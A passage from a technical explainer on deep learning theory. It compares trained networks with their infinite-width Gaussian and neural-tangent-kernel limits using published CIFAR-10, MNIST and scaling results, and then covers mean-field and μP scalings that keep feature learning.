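| man | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| woman | −0.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Vectors with two coordinates are enough to reproduce the table as dot products: king is $(0.71, 0.45)$, queen is $(0.71,-0.45)$, man is $(-0.71,0.45)$ and woman is $(-0.71,-0.45)$. The first coordinate represents royalty and the second represents gender, so king minus man plus woman equals queen, even though the data contained only pair counts.

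If gradient descent on the squared error starts from tiny random vectors, each coordinate grows at a rate proportional to an eigenvalue of the table. The eigenvalues here are 2 and 0.8, so gender takes about 2.5 times as long to appear as royalty. The similarities between words start near zero and end close to the values in the table. The kernel therefore changes completely during training, even though the data contain only pairwise statistics.

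Pairwise statistics might determine how quickly a language model improves with more data. Suppose the correlation between tokens $t$ places apart falls as $t^{-b}$. With $P$ training tokens, the sampling noise in an estimated correlation is about $P^{-1/2}$, so the model can detect correlations up to a distance of about $P^{1/(2b)}$. If the loss that remains with $t$ tokens of context falls as $t^{-c}$, it falls with data as $P^{-c/(2b)}$. With $b=1$ and $c=0.5$, for example, halving this remaining loss takes 16 times as much data. This argument assumes that a model can make full use of the context as soon as it can detect the correlations. The model may still rely on relations among many tokens within that context.

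A network in the Gaussian limit can also learn from higher-order statistics. If the two classes that Székely and colleagues constructed had only one input coordinate, the network would need relatively few examples to distinguish the class with two clumps from the class with one, because a degree-four polynomial of a single variable has only five coefficients. The network's kernel would stay fixed throughout training, and replacing the data with a Gaussian copy would remove all the structure it had learned.

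## Comparing trained networks with their Gaussian predictions

To find out whether a trained network behaves like its Gaussian limit, we compare it with the kernel that the limit assigns to it. Most such comparisons use image classifiers, and the outcome depends heavily on the architecture. On small colour photographs, a fixed kernel is more accurate than an ordinary fully connected network but a few percentage points less accurate than a good convolutional one. In at least one careful comparison, the kernel also improved more slowly as the dataset grew.

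### Three measurements

One measurement tracks how far the neural tangent kernel moves during training. Choose $P$ examples, compute the kernel matrix $K$ at the random start and the matrix $K'$ after training, and calculate their alignment:

$$A(K,K')=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K K'^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(KK^{\top})}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K'K'^{\top})}} .$$

$A$ is the cosine of the angle between the two kernel matrices, with each read as one long list of numbers. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) uses $1-A$ as a kernel distance. Multiplying a kernel by a positive constant does not change $A$, so this distance measures only how far the kernel has rotated.

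A small kernel distance can hide a large change in how fast a network learns. Suppose that 1,000 examples have balanced labels $y=\pm1$ and that the initial kernel matrix is the identity plus a matrix of ones. Training then adds $0.1\,yy^{\top}$. The eigenvalue along the labels rises from 1 to 101, so the network learns that direction 101 times as fast. But the kernel distance is only 0.005, because the matrix of ones dominates both kernels. If we first centre the kernels, which removes their constant part, the distance is 0.67. Centring the kernels, or measuring their alignment with $yy^{\top}$ as well as the distance, is therefore worthwhile.

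Another measurement compares the test accuracy of the full network with that of the linearised network, the straight-line approximation around the starting weights, after training both on the same data with the same optimiser. If the linearised network does worse, the full network may have benefited from changing its kernel. It is useful to compare both with the exact infinite-width kernel too, because the kernel of a single random network is a noisy estimate of it. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, found that replacing the exact kernel with the gradients of one random 128-channel network could lower test accuracy by 5 percentage points, even when the task was only to tell airplanes from cars.

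The software library *Neural Tangents* (2019) computes infinite-width predictions and builds the matching finite networks. In its introductory example, the average behaviour of 100 networks of width 2,048 agreed closely with the infinite-width prediction throughout training.

Finally, we can train the network and its kernel on datasets of increasing size $P$ and fit the test error of each with a power law, $P^{-\beta}$. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly the error falls with more data, which we cannot learn from the accuracy at a single dataset size.

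### How far the kernel moves

In 2020, Fort and colleagues tracked the kernel of a ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network with residual connections, as it trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel rotated fastest during the first two or three epochs (passes through the training set), then kept changing at a slower, steady rate. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so scheduled reductions in the learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

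To find out whether the rotation was useful, Fort and colleagues trained the full network for varying numbers of epochs, then linearised it and continued training. Linearising after three or four epochs cut the final error to a third or less of the error from linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs gave about the same error as training the full network throughout. The large learning rates of ordinary training explain only part of this, because full training at a very low learning rate still did better than linearised training during the first few epochs.

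Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, dispute that the kernel's improvement slows after an early phase. They trained a convolutional network on 64,000 images, extracted its kernel at many points during training, and fitted each kernel to the training set. The kernels' test error plotted against training time on a log-log scale fell along a straight line for most of training.

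The two results are compatible. If the error falls as $t^{-1/2}$ and is 0.4 after one epoch, it reaches 0.2 after four epochs and 0.1 after sixteen. Each fourfold increase in training time halves the error, but on linear axes this looks like a burst followed by a slow phase. The disagreement is about whether "slower" should mean slower per epoch or per doubling of training time. Either way, the kernel was still improving long after the first few epochs.

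The logarithmic plot also showed that the Gaussian limit described the network accurately for roughly the first 140 batches, or about half an epoch. During this period, which a plot with one point per epoch would have missed, the kernel hardly improved and the network performed much like its linearised version.

Vyas and colleagues also confirmed earlier findings that the kernel from the end of training, when fitted to the same examples, is about as accurate as the network. So a trained network can be close to a kernel method, but one whose kernel depends on the labels.

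The first correction in Roberts and colleagues' near-Gaussian theory lets the tangent kernel change but holds constant its higher-order counterparts, which contain further derivatives of the output. In one experiment, Vyas and colleagues found that these counterparts also change significantly during training, and that including their initial values was not enough to match the network's performance.

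### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. Arora and colleagues were the first to compute the exact tangent kernel of convolutional networks with pooling for all of CIFAR-10. They compared each kernel with a network of 1,024 channels, and left out data augmentation, batch normalisation and weight decay. Their best kernel had 11 layers and classified 77.4% of the test images correctly, against 82.9% for the corresponding network. The networks with pooling were 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate than their kernels at every depth from 4 to 21 layers.

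Lee, who had led the 2017 work on deep networks as Gaussian processes, ran a broader comparison with other colleagues. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, trained fully connected networks of width 2,048 and convolutional networks with 512 channels. Plain training meant a small constant learning rate and no weight decay, which keeps the network as close as possible to the theory's assumptions. These are their test accuracies in percent, without data augmentation:

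| Architecture | Network, plain training | Linearised network | Infinite-width NTK | Network with weight decay, large learning rate and early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 48.6 | 58.3 | 55.4 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7 | 55.8 | 66.8 | 77.5 |
| Convolutional, average pooling | 80.6 | About 70 | 77.0 | 82.4 |

The kernel outperforms a single fully connected network mainly because its regression formula gives the mean prediction over all random initializations. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 fully connected networks, accuracy rose from 46.2% to 58.1%, almost exactly the kernel's accuracy. Averaging 64 convolutional networks with pooling gave 85.2%, well above their kernel's 77.0%, so random initialization does not explain the difference between these networks and their kernel.

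The middle row shows that, without pooling, the infinite-width limit loses the effect of sharing filters across positions. Each position in the image has its own output weights, which are independent and have mean zero, so all terms linking different positions vanish from the covariance of the outputs. The kernel therefore compares each region of one image only with the same region of the other, and it would be exactly the same if the network used separate filters at every position.

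A finite network can benefit from sharing its filters. Lee and colleagues shifted the test images by a few pixels and found that a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A narrower convolutional network with weight decay, which is further from the kernel regime, lost much less accuracy.

Depth had a similar effect in Arora and colleagues' experiments. Increasing it from 6 to 21 layers raised the accuracy of networks without pooling from 64.1% to 75.6%, but lowered that of the corresponding kernels from 66.0% to 64.1%.

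### More data for the kernel

Networks for image classification usually train on augmented data, meaning randomly flipped, cropped or recoloured copies of the images. Augmentation was hard to use in kernel regression because the kernel matrix grows with the square of the number of examples, so it was unclear how much of the gap between networks and kernel regression was due to augmentation. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, spread the calculation over many machines and solved problems with up to five million examples. The largest kernel matrix took up about 100 terabytes.

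With 20 versions of each CIFAR-10 image, their best kernel, based on the Myrtle architecture (a compact convolutional design with pooling), reached 91.2% accuracy. The corresponding finite network reaches 96.0% with augmentation. The kernel achieves 94% of the network's gain over the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, but it makes 2.2 times as many errors. Saying that the kernel captures "most" of the performance therefore means little without specifying the measure.

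The accuracy gap between the kernel and the network is wider on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of similar photographs, than on the standard test set. The kernel's accuracy falls to 79.4% and the network's to 89.8%.

### What the architecture and preprocessing contribute

All of these kernels are fixed before regression uses the labels, yet their accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from about 59% to 91%. We can see where the improvement comes from by adding one ingredient at a time. The first and last figures below are from Adlam and colleagues. The rest are from Lee and colleagues and use NNGP kernels, which usually did slightly better than the NTK.

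| Fixed kernel | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel on raw pixels | About 60% |
| Fully connected network | 58.6% |
| Convolutional network without pooling | 66.7% |
| Convolutional network with average pooling | 78.0% |
| The same, with whitened images | 83.5% |
| The same, with flipped and cropped copies | 84.8% |
| Tuned Myrtle kernel, 20 versions of each image | 91.2% |

Using the fact that nearby pixels belong together adds about 8 points. Pooling adds another 11 because it averages over positions before the output weights act. This preserves the cross terms between positions, so the kernel compares every region of one image with every region of the other and still treats images as similar when an object has shifted. These comparisons are also why the kernels require so much computation. A pair of 32-by-32 images has about a million pairs of positions, and a pair of 224-by-224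 images, a common size for ImageNet, has 2,401 times as many.

Whitening rescales the principal directions of the images to make their variances more equal. If a direction has variance $\gamma$, the regularised version divides the coordinate along it by $\sqrt{\gamma+\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon=1$, directions with variances 100, 1 and 0.01 end up with variances 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01. The kernel can then learn patterns in the middle direction from fewer examples, while the weakest direction, which may be mostly noise, stays weak. Full whitening, with $\epsilon=0$, would make all three variances equal, but Lee and colleagues found that it reduces accuracy. The 5.5-point gain comes from whitening, which uses only the pixel covariances, not the labels.

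Preprocessing can raise accuracy even more. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reported 89% accuracy for an NNGP kernel that used flipped copies of the images and a milder form of pooling, which averages over small shifts. The images first passed through a single convolutional layer whose filters were random image patches. Adlam and colleagues' table of earlier results lists 82.2% for a kernel with the same form of pooling and flips, but apparently without the patches.

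The labels shaped these kernels only indirectly, through people who chose the architectures, filter sizes and preprocessing because they worked on labelled images. This manual search is a slow kind of feature learning outside the model. The theory explains how a network with a given architecture uses its data in the Gaussian limit, but not how anyone could have found that architecture from the data.

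### Is success on MNIST an accident?

Accuracy on MNIST doesn't distinguish these models well, because even simple classifiers score highly. A kernel that classified 98.5% of the digits correctly could look as good as a network that classified 99.5%, even though the network would make a third as many mistakes. Bordelon and colleagues found that the learning curves from theory, kernel regression and a trained network agreed closely on MNIST, which is stronger evidence that a Gaussian description works there.

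One likely reason is that the dataset's compilers scaled the digits to a common size and centred them, so a given pixel tends to show the same part of a digit in different images. A fully connected kernel compares images pixel by pixel and so depends on this alignment. Photographs of dogs and trucks are not aligned this way, and pooling partly compensates.

Vaintrob's word "accident" is a fair warning that the same kernel will do worse on harder images. Fully connected kernels reach only about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but fully connected networks do no better under the same conditions, so the drop in accuracy from MNIST to CIFAR-10 is not specific to Gaussian methods. The word is misleading if it is taken to mean that fixed kernels succeed only on MNIST, because they also do well on CIFAR-10 with pooling, whitening and augmentation.

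The plain Gaussian limit does not capture everything on MNIST either. *Renormalization Redux* mentions in a footnote that Berman and colleagues' renormalised description predicted significantly better than the NTK limit it was meant to correct.

### Where kernels do as well or better

Adlam and colleagues tested kernels on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. Their best kernel reached 44.7% accuracy. They compare this with 2022 results for finite networks trained without augmentation, which were 43.1% for a ResNet-18 and 45.4% for a newer architecture. With so few images per class and no augmentation, a network may be unable to learn features much better than those its architecture already supplies.

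Kernels of infinitely wide networks also predicted how well modified proteins from the shell of a virus would function, a task relevant to gene therapy. Across the benchmark's six ways of splitting the proteins into training and test sets, the kernel's rank correlation with the measured values beat the best published result on three, with the largest gap being 0.64 to 0.48, and fell short by 0.03 to 0.05 on the other three. On a collection of about 400,000 molecules, a kernel for graph networks achieved an average precision of 0.265, against 0.202 and 0.227 for two comparable finite networks and 0.301 for the best specialised method.

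Adlam and colleagues used labelled examples to tune these kernels, trying 1,000 settings for each problem, including the depth, the activation function and the type of pooling. They tuned on only 2,000 to 2,500 training examples because recomputing the full kernel each time would have taken too much computation. Kernel regression also has advantages unrelated to feature learning. It finds the exact minimum of its loss, averages over random initializations, and has a ridge that is easy to adjust.

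A kernel's success on a dataset therefore shows that fixed features are enough to reach that accuracy. To conclude that a particular network uses fixed features, we still need to measure its kernel.

### Different rates of improvement

Accuracy depends on dataset size, so Vyas and colleagues compared whole learning curves. The task was to distinguish dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic version of CIFAR-10. They trained the network and both of its kernels with the same optimiser, used the parameterisation in which all three have the same infinite-width limit, and kept the learning rate low enough for the kernel models to converge.

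| Learner | Exponent $\beta$ | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 64 channels in its first layer | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Initial NTK of the finite network | 0.185 | 42 times |

The network kept its advantage at widths of 16 and 1,024 (exponents of 0.276 and 0.279), and when training used the whole training set at every step, omitted momentum or ran to convergence. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the exponent to 0.262, still clearly above the kernel's. These results are for one pair of classes and one architecture, although a second dataset, of house numbers, gave similar results.

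A wide enough network must agree with its infinite-width kernel. So if a finite network does better than the kernel, widening it must eventually make it worse. Vyas and colleagues observed this with 4,000 training images. As they widened the network, the error fell at first and then rose towards the kernel's error. The rise was clearer on the house numbers, where they used only 1,000 images and up to 4,096 channels. This is consistent with the condition on $P/N$, because the width had exceeded the number of examples.

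A power law does not by itself indicate feature learning. In 2023, Adlam and colleagues found power laws over four to five orders of magnitude for three kernels on CIFAR-5m, with steeper slopes for the more elaborate architectures. In 2025 experiments, Karkada and colleagues found a comparable difference in training time between networks that learn features and lazy ones.

### Fine-tuning and language models

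Developers usually train a language model on a very large collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. A fixed kernel may describe fine-tuning well even if it describes the first stage badly. Let $w^*$ be the pretrained weights. If fine-tuning changes them only slightly, the network linearised at $w^*$ is a good approximation, and fine-tuning amounts to regression with the tangent kernel at $w^*$ instead of at the random initial weights.

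This is plausible when the pretrained model is already close to the right answer. In the earlier one-parameter model with $\alpha=1$, the kernel grows by only 10% if the output has to move by 0.1 instead of 1. For example, if we classify film reviews by asking a language model to complete the sentence "The film was", the model may already favour "great" after a positive review, and fine-tuning only has to strengthen this tendency. If we instead attach a new output layer with random weights, the model starts from arbitrary answers and its weights may have to move further.

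In experiments on images, Fort and colleagues showed that linearised training can match full training if the network is first trained normally for long enough. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on between 500 and 1,024,000 images, then used each kernel to fit 500 examples. Kernels from networks trained on more images performed better. Both experiments were favourable tests of these approximations because the classes were the same in both stages. In fine-tuning, the new task may need features that pretraining did not produce.

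A learned kernel that is held fixed cannot keep adapting as more data is added. When Vyas and colleagues fitted the kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images to datasets of increasing size, the scaling exponents were only 0.103 and 0.097, compared with 0.307 for the network. The learned kernels started with a large advantage, but the network gained more from additional data because it could keep changing its features. By the same reasoning, a kernel description of fine-tuning should be more reliable for a few hundred examples than for a few million.

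A kernel can describe fine-tuning well even if the Gaussian theory does not describe pretraining. The architecture and the variance of the random weights determine the kernel at initialization, whereas the kernel at the pretrained weights $w^*$ also depends on what the model learned from its pretraining data. In the Gaussian limit the two kernels would be identical, so pretraining could not improve the kernel. If the kernel at $w^*$ performs much better than the initial one, that is evidence that the model learned features during pretraining.

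In the parity task, suppose a network has learned the parity of six hidden bits and has a neuron that computes their product. Its tangent kernel contains a term that compares this product for two inputs. If the new task is the same parity with the labels reversed, regression on the product could learn it from a single example, while regression with the initial kernel would need hundreds of thousands.

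Ringel and colleagues give an indirect reason to doubt that a linear theory could describe trained transformers in general. If one did, a transformer would be equivalent to a linear model, yet linear models have been studied for a long time without reaching comparable performance. This argument applies to linear models whose features were chosen in advance, and does not rule out one whose features come from a trained transformer, as in fine-tuning. Ringel and colleagues also note in their 2025 review that networks "rarely" reach the infinite-width limit in practice. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists kernel regression among the solvable settings that provide intuition about realistic systems.

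Neither statement comes from measuring a frontier language model. Arora, Fort, Lee and Vyas and their colleagues compared kernels only with image classifiers, so we cannot infer from their results how far a frontier model's kernel moves during pretraining.

Measuring this would be difficult but possible with access to the weights at several stages of training. For a model with a trillion parameters, storing the gradients of one output for 1,000 inputs would take about 4,000 terabytes at four bytes per number. But the alignment formula uses only the dot products between gradients. Projecting each gradient onto 10,000 random directions would preserve the cosines between them to within about 0.01, and the projected gradients would fit into 40 megabytes.

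### Ways the comparison goes wrong

The result of the comparison can depend on the learning rate. A network trained at a very small learning rate stays closer to its kernel, so it is the right choice for testing the theory's predictions but is unrepresentative of networks in ordinary use. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a larger learning rate improved most networks by 1 or 2 points, but improved convolutional networks without pooling by 5 points in the standard parameterisation and hardly at all in the NTK parameterisation.

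The effect of weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, also depends on the parameterisation. A weight in the NTK parameterisation is $\sqrt N$ times as large as the corresponding weight in the standard one, so the same penalty is $N$ times as strong in a layer that receives $N$ inputs. Lee and colleagues found that weight decay helped by up to 6 points more in the NTK parameterisation, and they recovered much of the benefit in the standard one by rescaling the penalty layer by layer. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the ridge in kernel regression with the NTK in effect pulls them towards their random starting values.

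The kernel can have less error than the network on small datasets and more on large ones. With Vyas and colleagues' exponents, if the kernel had 20% less error at 1,000 examples, the two would have equal error at about 11,000, and the network would have 35% less error at a million. The results of an experiment that stopped at 5,000 examples would therefore favor the kernel.

Numerical problems can make a kernel look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues found that kernels with pooling start to fail at around 10,000 examples in 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding errors exceed the smallest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. The linearised network with pooling trains slowly because its kernel's eigenvalues are very unequal. After more than ten million training steps, the network still classified fewer than 90% of its training images correctly, so its 70% test accuracy in the table above partly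 reflects unfinished training. The exact kernel's 77% is the better estimate of what fixed features can achieve.

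## Infinite-width limits that keep feature learning

A very wide network can have a kernel that changes during training. The standard scaling freezes the kernel because it divides the output by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the width. If we divide by $N$ instead and raise the step size to match, each neuron changes by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the width grows, and the kernel adapts to the labels.

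### Dividing by $N$

Take a network with one hidden layer whose weights $a_i$ and $W_{ij}$ all start with variance 1, and leave the power of $N$ in the output open:

$$f(x)=N^{-q}\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,\sigma\big(h_i(x)\big).$$

Standard scaling has $q=\tfrac12$ and mean-field scaling has $q=1$. The derivative of the output with respect to one weight is of order $N^{-q}$. The tangent kernel adds up about $N$ squares of such derivatives, so it is of order $N^{1-2q}$. To change the output by an amount of order 1 in a fixed number of steps, we need a step size of order $N^{2q-1}$. Each weight then moves by

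$$N^{2q-1}\times N^{-q}=N^{q-1}.$$

For any $q$ below 1 this movement vanishes as the network widens, and at $q=1$ it does not.

| | Standard scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Sum over neurons divided by $\sqrt N$ | Sum over neurons divided by $N$ |
| Output before training | Order 1, random | Order $1/\sqrt N$ |
| Step size needed | Order 1 | Order $N$ |
| Movement of one weight | Order $1/\sqrt N$ | Order 1 |

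With mean-field scaling and step size $\eta N$, one step on the example $(x,y)$ is

$$a_i\to a_i-\eta\,(f-y)\,\sigma(h_i),\qquad W_{ij}\to W_{ij}-\eta\,(f-y)\,a_i\,\sigma'(h_i)\,x_j .$$

The width no longer appears. Every neuron follows the same rule, and the other neurons affect it only through their average, the output $f$. Physicists call such an average a mean field. Neurons that start as independent draws stay independent in the limit, so the probability distribution of a single neuron describes the whole network.

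The linear network with one scalar input shows how large the effect is. Under standard scaling, the term that lets its kernel grow contained a factor of $1/N$. Under mean-field scaling that factor disappears:

$$\Theta^2=\Theta_0^2+4\,(f^2-f_0^2).$$

Fitting a label of 1 now raises the kernel from 2 to 2.83 at any large width, instead of to 2.001 at width 1,000.

### Two kinds of limit

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified a large family of scalings for networks of any fixed depth. Each scaling specifies the powers of the width $N$ that set each layer's multiplier, the size of each layer's initial weights, and the learning rate. They call a scaling stable if activations and outputs do not grow with width, and nontrivial if training changes the output in the infinite-width limit.

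For every stable and nontrivial scaling, the activations in the last hidden layer change by an amount of order $N^{-r}$, where the chosen powers determine $r\ge0$. In the family above, $r=1-q$. By the theorem, the network learns features if $r=0$, and otherwise each training step changes the output exactly as a fixed-kernel method would.

This is more than a definition, because Yang and Hu define a kernel limit by how the output changes, without mentioning the hidden layers. The theorem fails for a linear network with one hidden layer if only the first layer trains, because the hidden activations change by a finite amount while the output still follows a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu therefore prove the theorem for two nonlinear activation functions, tanh and a smoothed ReLU, and expect it to hold for others. The number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows, so these limits, like the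 Gaussian one, describe networks whose width is large compared with the amount of training.

In the expansion in $1/N$, the kernel moves slightly and the output responds nonlinearly to the error. No scaling in the family therefore has this behaviour as its infinite-width limit, and it exists only as a correction at finite width.

### Default settings and learning rates

The usual defaults in deep learning software lead to a kernel limit. Consider a linear network with two hidden layers of width 1,000 and one input of length 1. The output is 1 below its target, and we update only the matrix between the hidden layers, with a learning rate of 0.1. The change in the output is the learning rate times the error times the squared length of the first hidden layer's activation vector. That squared length is about 1,000, so the output rises by about 100.

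To avoid this, the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to $1/N$. At a learning rate of 0.001, the output moves by 1, as it should, but a typical activation in the second hidden layer moves by only 0.03. At width 100,000, that activation would move by 0.003.

Yang and Hu divide the output by a further $\sqrt N$, which allows a constant learning rate and lets the second hidden layer change by a finite amount. The first layer would still barely change, so they also raise its effective learning rate by a factor of $N$. They call the result the maximal update parametrization, or μP, and prove that it is the only stable scaling in their family in which every layer changes as much as it can. With one hidden layer, μP is the same as mean-field scaling.

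The practical benefit is that learning rates carry over from narrow networks to wide ones. In their 2020 experiments with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, the largest usable learning rate fell as $1/N$ with the default settings and stayed constant in μP. If 0.1 works well at width 256, the default settings would require about 0.003 at width 8,192, whereas μP would keep 0.1. It is plausible that the best learning rate is constant too, because the updates to each layer also have the same size at every width, but a constant upper limit does not guarantee it. The μP rules are closely related to those that keep the first finite-width correction constant.

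### Pretraining gains nothing in a kernel limit

A common way to reuse a pretrained network is to discard its output layer and train a new one on the hidden activations. The new layer's predictions depend on the hidden layer only through the similarities $\frac1N\sum_i\sigma(h_i(x))\,\sigma(h_i(x'))$. In a kernel limit, pretraining changes every activation by a vanishing amount, so these similarities stay the same and the new layer performs only as well as one trained on a randomly initialized network.

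Yang and Hu prove that this remains true if the new training adjusts every layer, and even if a new deep network replaces the discarded output layer. The theorem does not apply if the old output layer is kept. In that case the network starts the new task from the function it has already learned. This can help if the tasks are similar, although the kernel has not changed.

They tested the prediction in 2020 with Word2Vec, a method for learning word embeddings from text, and scored the embeddings on analogies such as the earlier one with king, queen, man and woman. The kernel limit cannot solve these analogies. Each word's vector starts as a list of random numbers, and in a very wide network any two such vectors are almost perpendicular. Training in the kernel limit leaves them that way, so "king" stays as far from "queen" as from any other word.

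For the feature-learning limit, Yang and Hu could train an infinitely wide network exactly, because this network is linear. With one scalar input, for example, the weights of each neuron remain combinations of that neuron's two starting values:

$$a_i=A\,a_i^{(0)}+B\,W_i^{(0)},\qquad W_i=C\,a_i^{(0)}+D\,W_i^{(0)} .$$

The numbers $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are the same for every neuron, so tracking them is enough to track infinitely many neurons. With more inputs and outputs, the infinite network is equivalent to a finite one with as many hidden neurons as inputs and outputs combined.

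The infinitely wide feature-learning network did better on the analogies than both the kernel limit and networks of finite width. The finite networks approached its performance as they got wider. In a plot of the vectors for American cities and states, the two groups separated more clearly as width increased, while the kernel vectors looked random. The kernel limit also did far worse at recognising handwritten characters from a handful of examples, in a setup that kept the output layer.

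Under standard scaling, Vyas and colleagues' image classifiers eventually got worse as they got wider, so whether width helps or hurts can depend on the scaling.

### Kernels that depend on the labels

Bayesian learning gives another view of why the Gaussian limit ignores the labels. Let $C$ be the $P\times P$ matrix of similarities that a random network's hidden layer assigns to the training inputs. For a wide network, the probability of a particular $C$ is roughly $e^{-\Gamma(C)}$, where $\Gamma$ is proportional to $N$ and has its minimum at the NNGP kernel. If the labels $y$ contain noise of variance $\kappa$, then after seeing them the logarithm of the probability of $C$ is, up to a constant,

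$$-\tfrac12\,y^{\top}(C+\kappa I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\ln\det(C+\kappa I)-\Gamma(C).$$

The first two terms measure how well $C$ explains the labels. As Helias and colleagues point out, they are of order $P$, so if $P$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, $\Gamma$ dominates and $C$ stays at the NNGP kernel. If $P$ grows in proportion to $N$, the most probable $C$ is a compromise that depends on the labels. Mean-field scaling can make $C$ depend on the labels even with $P$ fixed, because it makes the outputs $\sqrt N$ times smaller. This is equivalent to making noiseless labels $\sqrt N$ times larger, so the first term is also proportional to $N$.

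Adaptive-kernel theories solve for this most probable $C$ and use it in the ordinary regression formula. Helias and colleagues trace the approach to Seroussi and coworkers, with related earlier work by Naveh and Ringel. The adaptive kernel is more flexible than Li and Sompolinsky's rescaled kernel because the labels can change its shape as well as its size.

We can solve the problem exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer, mean-field scaling and noiseless labels. If $K$ is the matrix of dot products among the training inputs, the most probable hidden-layer kernel is

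$$C=K+v\,yy^{\top},\qquad\text{where } v+v^2\,y^{\top}K^{-1}y=1 .$$

Inputs with the same label become more similar, and inputs with opposite labels become less similar. For two inputs of length 1 with cosine 0.5 and labels $+1$ and $-1$, $v=0.39$ and the cosine in the hidden layer falls to 0.08. If both labels are $+1$, the cosine rises to 0.68.

The change in the kernel does not help this network with its current task. A linear network can only compute linear functions, so its mean prediction is the same as that of ordinary linear regression with the original $K$. The new kernel could still help with a second task whose labels resemble those of the first.

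### What is still Gaussian

In the linear example, the preactivations of the hidden neurons remain exactly Gaussian after training. If we plotted the preactivations of randomly chosen neurons at the two inputs, we would see a Gaussian cloud whose shape depends on the labels. A Gaussian description of the activations is therefore compatible with feature learning, provided that the covariance can depend on the labels.

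With a nonlinear activation function, training usually changes the shape of the distribution of preactivations. Suppose the hidden neurons are ReLUs, the only training example is $x=1$ with label 1, and the weights have variance 1 before training. In the mean-field limit of Bayesian learning, 60% of the neurons end up active instead of 50%, and the positive preactivations are spread 1.5 times as widely as the negative ones. A theory that replaces this lopsided distribution with a Gaussian is an approximation, but it could still predict the output well.

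However, for any activation function and any width, the output is still exactly Gaussian when the hidden layer is fixed, and after we see the labels it follows the regression formula for that layer's kernel. "Gaussian" in an adaptive-kernel theory refers at least to this conditional statement, which doesn't restrict how the labels influence the kernel.

Gradient descent disturbs Gaussianity in a further way when there are two or more hidden layers. Let $W$ be the random matrix between two hidden layers. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients, multiplies by the transpose of $W$ to update the layer below. After one step, the lower activations therefore contain a term of the form $W^{\top}z$, where $z$ comes from the gradient, and the next forward pass multiplies them by $W$ again. In a linear network, neuron $i$ then receives

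$$\big(WW^{\top}z\big)_i=z_i\sum_jW_{ij}^2+\sum_j\sum_{k\neq i}W_{ij}W_{kj}\,z_k .$$

The first part converges to $z_i$ because the squares of the neuron's incoming weights sum to about 1, and the second part is approximately Gaussian. In a nonlinear network, $z_i$ is generally not Gaussian, and Yang and Hu show that a multiple of it remains in the preactivations however wide the network is.

The neurons nevertheless stay approximately independent draws from a common distribution, so averages over them are predictable. In a feature-learning limit, the output at each training step is therefore the same for every random initialization, without the Gaussian spread that the NNGP kernel and the NTK both predict.

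### The same targets at infinite and polynomial width

A feature-learning limit could be misleading in the opposite direction, by learning targets that no finite network of reasonable size could learn. Vaintrob and Hänni rule this out for Bayesian neural networks with fixed depth, mean-field scaling, Gaussian random weights and a non-polynomial activation function whose value and slope are bounded. The inputs are lists of $d$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, with all $2^d$ lists equally likely.

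The learner draws a network at random, with a probability proportional to its prior probability times

$$e^{-N\beta\,\hat{\mathcal L}},$$

where $\hat{\mathcal L}$ is the mean squared error on the training examples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the learner favours a good fit. The factor $N$ lets the data compete with the prior at every width.

They measure the complexity of a target by its reduced entropy,

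$$s(\varepsilon)=\limsup_{N\to\infty}\;-\frac1N\log\Pr\big[\text{a random network has mean squared error at most }\varepsilon\big],$$

where the error is an average over all possible inputs. Fitting a target by chance becomes exponentially unlikely as the network widens, and $s$ is the cost per neuron in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. In the ReLU example above, producing the label 1 at the single input costs 0.52 nats per neuron. A random network of width 100 therefore comes close to that label with a probability of roughly $e^{-52}$. Under standard scaling the cost per neuron would be zero, because outputs near 1 are common.

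The main theorem concerns a family of targets, one for each $d$. "Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of $d$, and the error must go to zero as $d$ grows. The following statements are then equivalent:

- The infinitely wide network learns the targets from polynomially many examples.
- A network of polynomial width learns them from polynomially many examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes them.
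- The reduced entropy of the targets is polynomial.

Parity is a good test of feature learning because a fixed kernel can need exponentially many examples to learn it. A small network can compute the parity of six bits from their sum, which takes only seven values. It can use six neurons that each switch on at a different value of the sum, with output weights of alternating sign, and a seventh that is always on. For $k$ bits, $k+1$ such neurons are enough.

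### Cloning and sampling neurons

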